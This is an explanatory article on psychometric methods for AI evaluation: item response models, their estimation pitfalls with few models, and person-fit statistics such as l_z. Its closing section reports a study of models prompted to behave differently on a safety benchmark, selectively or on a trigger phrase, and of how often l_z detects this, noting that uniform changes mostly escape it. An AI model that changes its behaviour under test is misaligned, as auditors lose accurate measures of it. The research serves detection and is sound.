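# Measuring whether AI systems' errors are consistent and human-calibrated

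## What consistent and human-calibrated errors are

Evaluations of AI systems usually report only the share of test questions a system answers correctly. Researchers who study the consistency of errors ask which questions the system gets wrong, whether it gets the same ones wrong every time, and how its pattern of mistakes compares with people's. Most of their tools come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that designs and analyses tests.

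Suppose two models take a ten-question test. The questions are numbered from easiest to hardest for humans, measured by the share of people who answer wrongly. Almost everyone gets question 1 right, and most people miss question 10. In the table, 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
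| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Each question with its own score is an item, and each row of ones and zeros is a response pattern. Both patterns add up to 7, but the models have the same result on only four items. Model A gets items 1 to 3 right and items 8 to 10 wrong, and Model B does the reverse, so which model is more useful depends on which of these items the work resembles. A teacher would expect Model A's pattern from a decent student, but would check the first three questions for a misprint after seeing Model B's.

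In real data, too, equal scores can hide a large disagreement. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and AI agents used the same search engine to answer 500 questions about a collection of PDF documents. The people and the best agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both scored 82.2%. Only one side was right on 107 questions, with 54 solved only by the people and 53 only by the agent. Some of this disagreement is probably luck, since people tire and models vary from run to run. But pairs of models with similar scores agreed with each other a good deal more than the people agreed with Gemini, which suggests that some of it is systematic.

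### Four questions about errors

"Consistent errors" can mean several things, and it helps to put them as questions:

1. Does the model repeat its mistake when someone asks again?
2. Do its errors become more frequent as items get harder for people?
3. Do its errors change with skill as people's errors do?
4. Are they the same mistakes that people make?

Testing whether a model repeats its errors requires running the same item many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally took at least 30 samples per question and split each model's error into bias, a steady pull towards a particular wrong outcome, and variance, the scatter between runs. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". If Model B gives the same wrong answers to items 1 to 3 in all 30 runs, its errors are perfectly stable but quite unlike a person's. Another model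 might miss three of the five hardest items in every run, but a different three each time. Its errors fall where people's do, but nobody can predict whether it will get item 9 right on a given run.

Difficulty concordance, the link between errors and human difficulty, varies a lot between tests. On 160 reasoning items in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people were right 82.5% of the time on the items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of the time on the items it missed, which is close to Model A. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) give an example closer to Model B, in which models advise a user to walk to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away, even though the car would stay at home. They built 1,145 items around overlooked requirements of this kind, and the best of twelve models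 avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. They selected items that made models fail, so the figure doesn't estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

Any such comparison needs a measure of human difficulty that does not depend on the models. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses the error rates of a nationwide cohort on Korean college-entrance mathematics. Signals computed from the models' outputs, such as answer length, predicted the models' accuracy better than these human error rates did. But those signals measure what is hard for models, so they cannot be used to test whether a model fails where people fail.

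Answering the question about skill requires testing more than one level of ability. In chess, where ratings put players on a common scale, researchers can check whether a program set to play like a beginner makes a beginner's mistakes. They can also ask a language model to imitate a stated level by giving it a written description of a person. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b 1,300 such descriptions, matched to Korean adults by age, education, region and sex. Answering as each person, the model rated how well that person could do seven computer tasks. Among real respondents aged 60 and over with primary education or less, 86.3% chose the lowest rating on all seven tasks. None of the simulated respondents in that group did. These are self-ratings, not test answers, so they are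 only indirect evidence about mistakes, but they show that a model can completely fail to reproduce the bottom of the human range.

Finally, two test-takers can miss the same item in different ways, but a table of ones and zeros would record both errors as 0. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Both tried to name the 175 pictures in a standard clinical test. On seven of the ten pictures hardest for the patients, their most common error was a made-up word. For most of those ten, LLaVA's most common error was to give no answer or a word with a related meaning.

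### Ability, difficulty and the logistic function

To judge whether an error is surprising, one needs to know how likely it was. Psychometricians put test-takers and items on one scale. A test-taker, human or model, has an ability, written θ, and an item has a difficulty, written b. The most common formula for the chance of a right answer is the logistic function:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

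The number a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. With a = 1, the chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

| θ − b | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |

So b is the ability at which the chance of success is one half, ignoring guessing. The unit of the scale is the logit. A test-taker two logits above an item still misses it about one time in eight, so a single easy mistake proves little. Model B's three easy mistakes, together with its perfect record on the hard items, are harder to attribute to chance.

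### Three meanings of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" has three separate uses in this literature, and they are easy to mix up.

The most familiar kind of calibration is confidence calibration, which means that a model that states 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The gap grew on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%.

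More recently, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that survived an audit, it gave itself a 61.7% chance on average and solved nine, or 10.3%. The stated chances were still of some use for ranking, because a solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

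Confidence calibration does not depend on how hard items are for humans. Suppose Models A and B each answer seven of ten items correctly and state 70% confidence on every item. Both have perfect confidence calibration, but a user can't tell from the stated confidence which three items each model will get wrong.

In psychometrics, calibrating an item means estimating its b, and often its a, from a set of answers, which can come from people or from models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two studies by Lalor and colleagues. In 2016 they calibrated a language test on human answers, and in 2019 they estimated item properties from crowds of neural networks and found discrepancies between the items' difficulty for humans and for machines. The estimates depend on who takes the test. If every test-taker resembled Model B, items 1 to 3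 would be rated the hardest.

The remaining use is anchoring, which places the model on a scale set by human performance. Song and Hong did this by estimating item parameters from 6,245 adults and holding them constant while scoring the simulated respondents. On the computer tasks, the average person scored 0.31 logits and the average simulated person scored 2.72.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a simpler anchor. They subtract the human mean on a task from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. They call such a profile jagged, and note that it is so only by comparison with people. But the method uses total scores, so it would give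 Models A and B the same result on our ten-item test.

A model's errors are human-calibrated to the extent that they fall where the errors of people of similar ability fall, on a scale set by people's results. "Calibrated" here means anchored to that scale and does not refer to the model's stated confidence.

### What people infer from a mistake

This matters because users usually see only a few of a system's answers and guess the rest. The logistic function shows what a sensible guess would be if the system resembled a person. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be weak (θ = 0) or strong (θ = 2), and then sees it fail once. If the item was easy (b = −2), the weak system fails 12% of the time and the strong one 1.8%, so the probability that the system is weak rises from 50% to 87%. If the item was hard (b = 2), the failure rates are 88% and 50%, and the probability rises only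 to 64%.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people reason about AI in roughly this way, assuming that what is hard for humans is hard for the system. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to the 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right against 67% for people, and it missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. Participants who had to predict its results still expected it to do worse on problems people find hard, though the decline they expected was about half as steep as the one they expected for a human. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one, which was a mistake for this system because its error rate barely varied with human difficulty.

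In a separate field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Among parents who saw answers that a person might plausibly have given through a misunderstanding, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw equally useless but stranger answers.

Bad guesses of this kind can make a more capable model give worse results in use. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who works out the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it is always right. The same user sees the second model handle multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all three, and gets wrong answers a third of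 the time if the three kinds of problem come up equally often. People also carry expectations from one task to a quite different one. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 people in which a 10-point higher belief about an AI's accuracy on one task was associated with a 3 to 4 point higher starting belief about its accuracy on the next.

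### Do easy mistakes reduce reliance more than hard ones?

It is less clear that these beliefs change what people do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses and money at stake. The researchers split 577 US adults into six groups and showed them an AI tool that drew diagrams from written prompts. Each participant watched ten attempts, in which the researchers had planted one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

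Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what you expect to earn with the tool, so someone who expects to succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

As predicted, participants bid less after seeing more errors. The mean bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The prediction about difficulty failed. Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The effect of difficulty was also not significantly larger when there were several errors (p = 0.733).

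The data only partly supported the last hypothesis, that easy errors would do at least as much damage as hard errors that outnumbered them by two, give or take 5 cents. The result was significant for three easy errors against five hard ones (p = 0.016) but just missed the threshold for one against three (p = 0.050).

The sample was large enough that a difference of 5 cents would probably have shown up, so a big effect on the average bid seems unlikely. But the average could miss a change in how people bid, because the new diagrams included both easy and hard ones. A participant who fully understood that the tool fails on simple diagrams would bid low on those and high on the complex ones, and their average bid might barely change. Difficulty may also have mattered in other ways. Survey ratings of how useful AI is shifted with the difficulty of the errors (p = 0.036), and in an exploratory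 analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

Anthis and colleagues suspect that users care more about being able to see where a tool fails than about whether it fails like a person. For example, people rely on calculators without hesitation, though calculators are nothing like people. In their experiment, both error patterns were easy to spot because each followed the complexity of the diagram. They suggest a follow-up in which the errors depend on something users would hardly notice, such as unusual characters in the labels.

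## Item response models: predicting which questions a model should miss

An item response model estimates the probability that a test-taker of a given ability will answer each item correctly, so it predicts which items an AI system should get right and which it should miss. Psychometricians developed these models for human exams and call the field item response theory (IRT). AI researchers now fit them to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare systems. Common versions describe each item with one to four properties.

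### The Rasch model

The simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model (1PL), gives an item only a difficulty:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

σ is the logistic function given earlier, so this is the earlier formula with a = 1. Chess ratings use the same formula, with the opponent's strength in place of b.

Suppose the difficulties in the ten-item test of Models A and B run from −2.25 to 2.25 logits in steps of 0.5. The best estimate of a test-taker's ability is the θ at which the chances of success on the ten items add up to the actual score. For a score of 7, θ is 1.22, which gives a 97% chance of success on item 1, 62% on item 7, 49% on item 8 and 26% on item 10.

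Models A and B both scored 7, so both get θ = 1.22. Under the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information about ability in the answers, so it doesn't matter which seven items were right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, proves that no other model in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on θ − b has this property. Treating average accuracy as a complete summary of ability therefore implicitly assumes the Rasch model.

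Model A's pattern is still about 36,000 times as probable as Model B's. If you divide the first probability by the second, the ability cancels, leaving e raised to the difference between the total difficulty of items 8 to 10 and that of items 1 to 3, or e^10.5. Person-fit statistics, such as l_z, start from this kind of calculation.

### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model (2PL) drops that assumption and lets a vary from item to item, which restores the full formula:

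$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

These are the chances of success for a test-taker of ability 1:

| Item difficulty b | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A model misses the item at b = −1 27% of the time if a = 0.5, but less than 2% of the time if a = 2. Whether a miss on an easy item counts as strange therefore depends on a as well as b.

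When items differ in discrimination, which of two items is harder can depend on the test-taker's ability. Suppose item X has b = 0 and a = 0.5, and item Y has b = 0.5 and a = 2. A test-taker at θ = −1 gets X right 38% of the time and Y only 5%. At θ = 2 the order reverses, with 73% for X and 95% for Y. The 2PL therefore predicts that a strong model will miss X more often than Y, even though X has the lower b.

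The 2PL also changes how right answers count toward the ability estimate, which now depends on the summed discriminations of the items a test-taker got right. Suppose a is 0.5 for items 1 to 3, 1 for items 4 to 7 and 2 for items 8 to 10. Model A's estimated ability is then 1.06 and Model B's is 2.63, although both scored 7. Model B's is higher because the three items that only it got right discriminate sharply. Getting a harder item right does not raise the estimate more unless the item also has a higher discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "capability" should mean in AI evaluation, warns that readers who take θ for a refined accuracy score will misread such differences.

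Psychometricians disagree about whether the extra parameter is worth having. Under the Rasch model, a one-logit advantage multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every item, so the logit is a fixed unit, whereas under the 2PL the multiplier varies by item. One school therefore keeps the Rasch model and discards items that don't fit it. The other, as Stanford AIMS Lab describes it, objects that this discards information about which items separate test-takers.

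### Guessing and slips

Neither version allows for luck. On a question with four options, a test-taker who knows nothing is right about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c:

$$P(\text{right}) = c + (1 - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

With c = 0.25, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, and one whose ability is three logits below that difficulty still answers correctly 29% of the time. The curve is also flatter. Its slope at b is a(1 − c)/4, which *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives as an alternative measure of discrimination.

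Ignoring the floor can produce effects that aren't there. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, studied 1,000 open-weight models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On the science and mathematics questions, stronger models seemed to lose more accuracy than weaker ones as the reasoning in a question got deeper, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the slope of the decline. But weak models were already near the floor, so their accuracy could not fall much further. When Paquin and Jain simulated answers from a 3PL with no such effect built in, they got a correlation of −0.90. A real but very modest effect remained when they accounted for the floor in their analysis.

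The four-parameter model (4PL) adds a ceiling d for slips:

$$P(\text{right}) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Under the Rasch model, a test-taker whose ability is four logits above an item's difficulty misses it 1.8% of the time. If the item has a ceiling of d = 0.95 and no guessing, the miss rate is 6.7%, nearly four times as high. A ceiling therefore makes easy mistakes less surprising, just as a floor makes lucky successes less surprising. Both the ceiling and the floor are properties of the item, so they apply to every test-taker. A low d can reflect an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key, but it can't explain why Model B alone misses items that every similar model gets right.

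### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Researchers have to estimate θ, a and b from a table with one row per model, one column per item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Joint estimation starts with rough abilities, such as each model's accuracy, and fits a logistic curve to each column to get the item parameters. It then uses those parameters to find the ability that makes each row most probable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The answers determine abilities and difficulties only relative to each other, so the analyst has to choose a zero and a unit, usually by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

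Joint estimation adds an unknown ability for every model tested, so the item estimates don't converge to the true values however many models take the test. The standard fix, marginal maximum likelihood, treats the abilities as draws from a distribution and averages over it. This removes the individual abilities but requires an assumption about the distribution's shape, which is normally taken to be a bell curve.

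The method also assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one item does not predict success on another. Questions about the same reading passage violate this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may miss all of them.

This procedure estimates difficulty only from models' answers. An item gets a high b because few of the models in the table solved it, which might be due to a rare fact, a quirk of formatting or a bad answer key. In *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, difficulties estimated from 35 models had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings of difficulty. The models' raw error rates correlated with the human ratings about as well, so the IRT fit didn't cause the weak correlation. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared model-based and human difficulty on several datasets. It found weak positive correlations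 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and mostly none or negative ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

Noise in human ratings lowers such correlations. Even so, if a model's errors fit an IRT curve estimated from other models, that shows only that it fails like a typical AI system. Testing whether it fails like a person requires item difficulties estimated from people's answers, as in Song and Hong's study.

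### Few models and thousands of items

AI benchmarks usually have many questions and few models answering them, whereas a human exam might have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions. This difference causes more problems for item response models than one might expect.

Suppose four models have abilities −1, 0, 1 and 2, and only the two strongest solve an item. With b = 0.5 and a = 1, the probability of these four results is 0.26. With a = 4 it is 0.77, and with a = 10 it is 0.99. The fit keeps improving as a grows, so the best estimate of a is infinity. Similarly, for an item that every model solves, the best estimate of b is minus infinity. A clean split by ability is common among a few dozen models, though it would be very unlikely among thousands of candidates.

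The usual remedy is a prior, a mild assumption that extreme values are unlikely. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much it helps. They collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting the response each benchmark rewards, often a refusal, as a right answer. They then split the models into two halves at random and fitted a 2PL to each half. From the first fit they took the 25 items with the highest discrimination and checked how much of it those items kept in the second, averaging over ten splits:

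| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Some shrinkage is inevitable, because the top 25 items in any noisy list rank there partly by luck. But without priors, most of the apparent discrimination was noise. Overestimating discrimination can make an ordinary lapse look almost impossible. A test-taker two logits above an item misses it 12% of the time if the item's discrimination, a, is 1, but the predicted rate drops to 0.25% if the fit inflates a to 3.

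Noise also makes it hard to choose between the four versions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. The 2PL scored better than the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks by AIC, but the Rasch model scored better on seven by BIC, which penalises parameters more heavily. Adding a guessing floor improved AIC on one benchmark, and adding a ceiling helped on none. The researchers chose the 2PL, partly because fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark, though some of that spread is presumably noise.

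Model abilities also cluster, because developers build many models by modifying others. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, covering 50 combinations of base family and size. They fitted the 2PL separately to two random halves of 500 models, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. Because both halves contained closely related models, this stability shows little about how the items would behave for a new kind of model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) excludes fine-tuned, merged and distilled models because clusters of near-copies can skew the fit.

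Difficulty estimates from smaller samples of models can look stable because the fits being compared share most of their models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that with 12 models, removing any one of them left difficulties that correlated on average at 0.97 or more with the originals. But the two fits being compared had 11 models in common, so a fairer test would compare the original difficulties with those estimated from 12 different models.

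### How the estimation tools perform

With real data, nobody can check an estimate against the true value, so Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, used simulation. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial answers under three common IRT models, and tested how well four estimation methods recovered the original values across 18,000 conditions. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (which draws many plausible sets of parameters), variational inference (which finds a quicker approximation), and a neural network estimator.

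No tool worked well in every setting. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle that size gave unreliable results, both for individual items and for the ranking of AI models, when there were few models or when their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. If anything, the test was generous, because IRT models had generated the answers, and real answers may not follow any of these formulas.

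Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tried to fit item response models to results from 2,211 language models on six sets of benchmark questions. The R package mirt, which uses a classical method, failed to converge on the four largest sets. They left out the Python package py-irt, which uses variational inference, because it had been much less accurate in their simulations. Their own method treats the log-odds of success as ability times discrimination plus a constant for each item, and solves for one set of unknowns at a time by least squares. It ran 41 to 86 times faster than the quickest alternative, which makes large datasets practical to fit but doesn't solve the problem of having few language models.

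The neural estimator in the simulation study uses a design called PSN-IRT, from *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025). One small network takes a model's identity and outputs θ, and a second takes an item's identity and outputs a, b, c and d. The 4PL formula combines these into a probability of success, and training adjusts both networks to make the predictions match the answers. On data from 12 models and 41,871 items, PSN-IRT predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 71% to 72% for conventional 4PL fits.

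Good predictions don't guarantee good item parameters, however. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 different patterns, so many of the 41,871 items must share the same pattern. The network receives only an item's identity, not its text, so it has no basis for telling those items apart, let alone for giving each one four meaningful parameters. Zhou and colleagues checked stability by retraining on random subsets of the items, and the parameters correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. But every subset used the same 12 models, so the check doesn't address the worry that different models would produce different parameters. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) similarly objects that the method gives single values without any measure of uncertainty, and that these values are least trustworthy for items with few contrasting answers.

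### Is one ability enough?

All the versions so far give each model a single ability score, θ, so a model with a higher θ should have a better chance of answering every item correctly than a model with a lower one. In *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) argue that this does not hold for language models, even within narrow benchmarks. They used the answers of 112 models to questions from ten benchmarks.

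When Yao and colleagues fitted a two-parameter logistic (2PL) model without requiring discrimination to be positive, many items had zero or negative discrimination. Stronger models do worse on items with negative discrimination. The fitted curves were also far too extreme. They predicted that nearly all models would succeed or nearly all would fail on more than 40% of 3,000 items, but the models were unanimous on only 80. Yao and colleagues then compared pairs of models on the mathematics benchmarks MathQA and GSM8K and found that stronger models routinely missed items that weaker ones had solved.

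I don't think all of this counts against a single ability.

The comparison of pairs is weaker evidence than it seems. Under the Rasch model, a strong model at θ = 1 misses 27% of the items at b = 0 that a weak model at θ = 0 solves, even though a single ordering holds exactly. Under the 2PL, the stronger model only has a better chance of answering correctly, and one answer per item can't reveal that chance. The overconfident curves look like the extreme estimates that priors are meant to prevent.

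Negative discrimination is harder to dismiss, but faulty questions cause some of it. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a study by Truong and colleagues that searched nine benchmarks for items that models were more likely to miss the better they did on the rest of the test. In the best case, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were invalid, with problems such as wrong answer keys and grading bugs.

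Researchers can run a cleaner test on AI systems because they can ask a model the same question many times and estimate its chance of success directly. If one model is more likely to succeed on some questions and another on others, and the differences are larger than sampling error would explain, no single ordering of the models holds for every question.

Yao and colleagues propose to drop the line altogether. In their joint-embedding model, JE-IRT, each model and each question is a vector, a list of coordinates in a shared space. The direction of a question's vector represents what it is about, and the length represents how hard it is. A model's ability on a question is the length of its own vector measured along the question's direction:

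$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{E_Q \cdot E_M}{\lVert E_Q \rVert} - \lVert E_Q \rVert\right)$$

Here E_M is the model's vector, E_Q is the question's vector, and ‖E_Q‖ is the length of E_Q. In a two-dimensional example, one model has the vector (3, 1) and another has (1, 3). On a question at (1, 0), the first model's probability of answering correctly is σ(3 − 1) = 0.88 and the second's is σ(1 − 1) = 0.50. On a question at (0, 1), these probabilities swap, so neither model is stronger overall.

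JE-IRT computes a question's vector from its text, so it can make predictions for questions no model has answered. With 256 dimensions, it predicted whether a model would answer correctly with about 75% accuracy, but it transfers poorly to unfamiliar material. When Yao and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time during training, average prediction accuracy on the missing benchmark fell to 63%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it fell from 80% to 27%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

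A less drastic option is to keep the 2PL and fit several abilities for each model. How much this helps depends on the test. Paquin and Jain gave each model one ability for science and mathematics and another for everything else. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. Adding the second improved predictions of held-out answers by a total of 244 nats, a unit of log-probability, which is statistically clear but only about 0.0003 nats per answer. One ability would be enough for most models, but a few tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, were much better at science and mathematics.

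On the safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a second ability to the item response model improved its predictions of held-out data by 14,718 nats, or about 0.02 per answer. That gain is roughly sixty times larger than the other study's, though the comparison is rough because the two studies held out data in different ways. The second ability helped because AI models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and a single "safety ability" can't account for both results.

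*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* supports a position between these. Estimating two to five abilities per benchmark gave no consistent improvement over estimating one, but estimating a single ability across all benchmarks hid real changes. For example, Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training while its estimated overall ability rose. One ability per benchmark therefore seems a reasonable default, provided someone checks it.

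Adding abilities to an item response model can make strange errors harder to detect. If Model B's three easy misses were all about geometry, a fit with a separate geometry ability would give Model B a low estimate for that ability, and the misses would no longer be improbable. With enough abilities, almost any response pattern becomes expected. Analysts can guard against this by choosing the number of abilities based on how well the fit predicts held-out models' responses, before they look at the errors of the model in question.

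## Person-fit statistics: testing one model's pattern of errors

An item response model estimates a test-taker's chance of success on each item, so an analyst can calculate how probable the test-taker's whole response pattern was. Statistics that do this measure person fit. Exam boards use them to look for cheating. In AI evaluation, they can identify a system like Model B, which has an ordinary score but makes unusual mistakes.

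### Guttman errors

The simplest person-fit statistic counts Guttman errors, which are pairs of items in which the test-taker misses the easier one and passes the harder one. Model A makes none on the ten-item test. Model B misses items 1 to 3 and passes the seven harder items, which gives 3 × 7 = 21 Guttman errors, the maximum possible for a score of 7. Dividing the count by this maximum gives a scale from 0 for a perfectly ordered pattern to 1 for a perfectly reversed one.

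The count needs only an order of difficulty, which a researcher can take from human error rates without fitting a model. Survey researchers also use the count to find careless respondents, as *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* describes. But it weights every pair equally, so missing an item and passing one that is barely harder adds as much to the total as missing the easiest item and passing the hardest. Ordinary test-takers also make some Guttman errors by chance, and the count alone doesn't show how many to expect.

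### The l_z statistic

If a test-taker passes three of six items that follow the Rasch model, with difficulties of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the estimated ability is 0 because the difficulties are symmetrical around zero. The chances of success are then 0.92, 0.82, 0.62, 0.38, 0.18 and 0.08. Multiplying the chances of the six results gives a probability of 0.22 for passing exactly the three easiest items and 0.000027 for passing exactly the three hardest.

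These probabilities are hard to compare across tests, because any particular pattern becomes less probable as a test gets longer. The statistic l_z, which some software calls Zh, solves this by comparing the pattern with what the item response model predicts for a test-taker of the same ability. It starts from the logarithm of the pattern's probability, the log-likelihood:

$$l = \sum_i \left[ X_i \ln P_i + (1 - X_i)\ln(1 - P_i) \right]$$

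X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of success. The next step subtracts the value of l that the model predicts on average and divides by its standard deviation:

$$l_z = \frac{l - E(l)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(l)}}$$

$$E(l) = \sum_i \left[ P_i \ln P_i + (1 - P_i)\ln(1 - P_i) \right]$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(l) = \sum_i P_i(1 - P_i)\left[\ln\frac{P_i}{1 - P_i}\right]^2$$

In the example, the expected log-likelihood is −2.81 and the standard deviation is 1.29. The orderly pattern, with the three easiest items correct, has a log-likelihood of −1.51, so its l_z is about +1.0. The reversed pattern, with the three hardest correct, has a log-likelihood of −10.51 and an l_z of about −6.0. On the ten-item test, l_z is +1.2 for Model A and −5.5 for Model B.

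The difference between l and its expected value is a sum with one term per item, so an analyst can see which answers produced a low l_z:

| Item difficulty | Chance of success | Term if right | Term if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 0.92 | +0.19 | −2.31 |
| −1.5 | 0.82 | +0.27 | −1.23 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | +0.19 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.31 | +0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | −1.23 | +0.27 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | −2.31 | +0.19 |

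Missing the easiest item lowers the statistic over seven times as much as missing the item at −0.5. An item exactly at the test-taker's ability would add nothing to it, because neither a right nor a wrong answer would be surprising.

A strongly negative l_z means the pattern is improbable for someone of that ability. If l_z followed the normal curve, 5% of ordinary test-takers would fall below −1.64. A positive value means the pattern is more orderly than average, and +1.0 is the highest value possible with a score of 3 on this test.

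### Auditing safety benchmarks

A developer or regulator might want to know whether a model behaves differently during a test than it normally does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked whether l_z can reveal this. They used 196 items from HarmBench, a safety benchmark on which models score higher for refusing harmful requests, and prompted ordinary models to change their behaviour. Some changed it on every item, some only in the category of harm where they were weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

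The researchers call all of this sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance. Here the models became more cautious, which raised their estimated ability and made them look safer than they normally are. l_z depends less on the direction of the change than on whether the change is selective.

The auditor knew the item parameters but not which runs were altered, and had no normal run of the suspect model for comparison. The researchers set the cutoff so that l_z would flag 10% of 171 genuine models.

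| Where the behaviour changed | Altered runs that l_z flagged |
|---|---|
| The weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Items with the trigger only | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Selective changes are easy to detect because they break the order of difficulty. It is improbable that a model would refuse everything in its worst category but still comply with requests elsewhere that are easier to refuse. A uniform change, which makes a model more cautious on every item, may produce the same answers as a model that was more cautious to begin with, so the ability estimate simply rises. The median shift in that estimate was 1.69 logits for the uniform runs, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective ones. The share of uniform runs detected ranged from about 20% to 70%, depending on the wording of the prompt.

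Detecting the uniform changes required an earlier estimate of the model's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and compared the two estimates. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs. The two tests together caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each kind, but using both gives an honest model two chances to be wrongly flagged.

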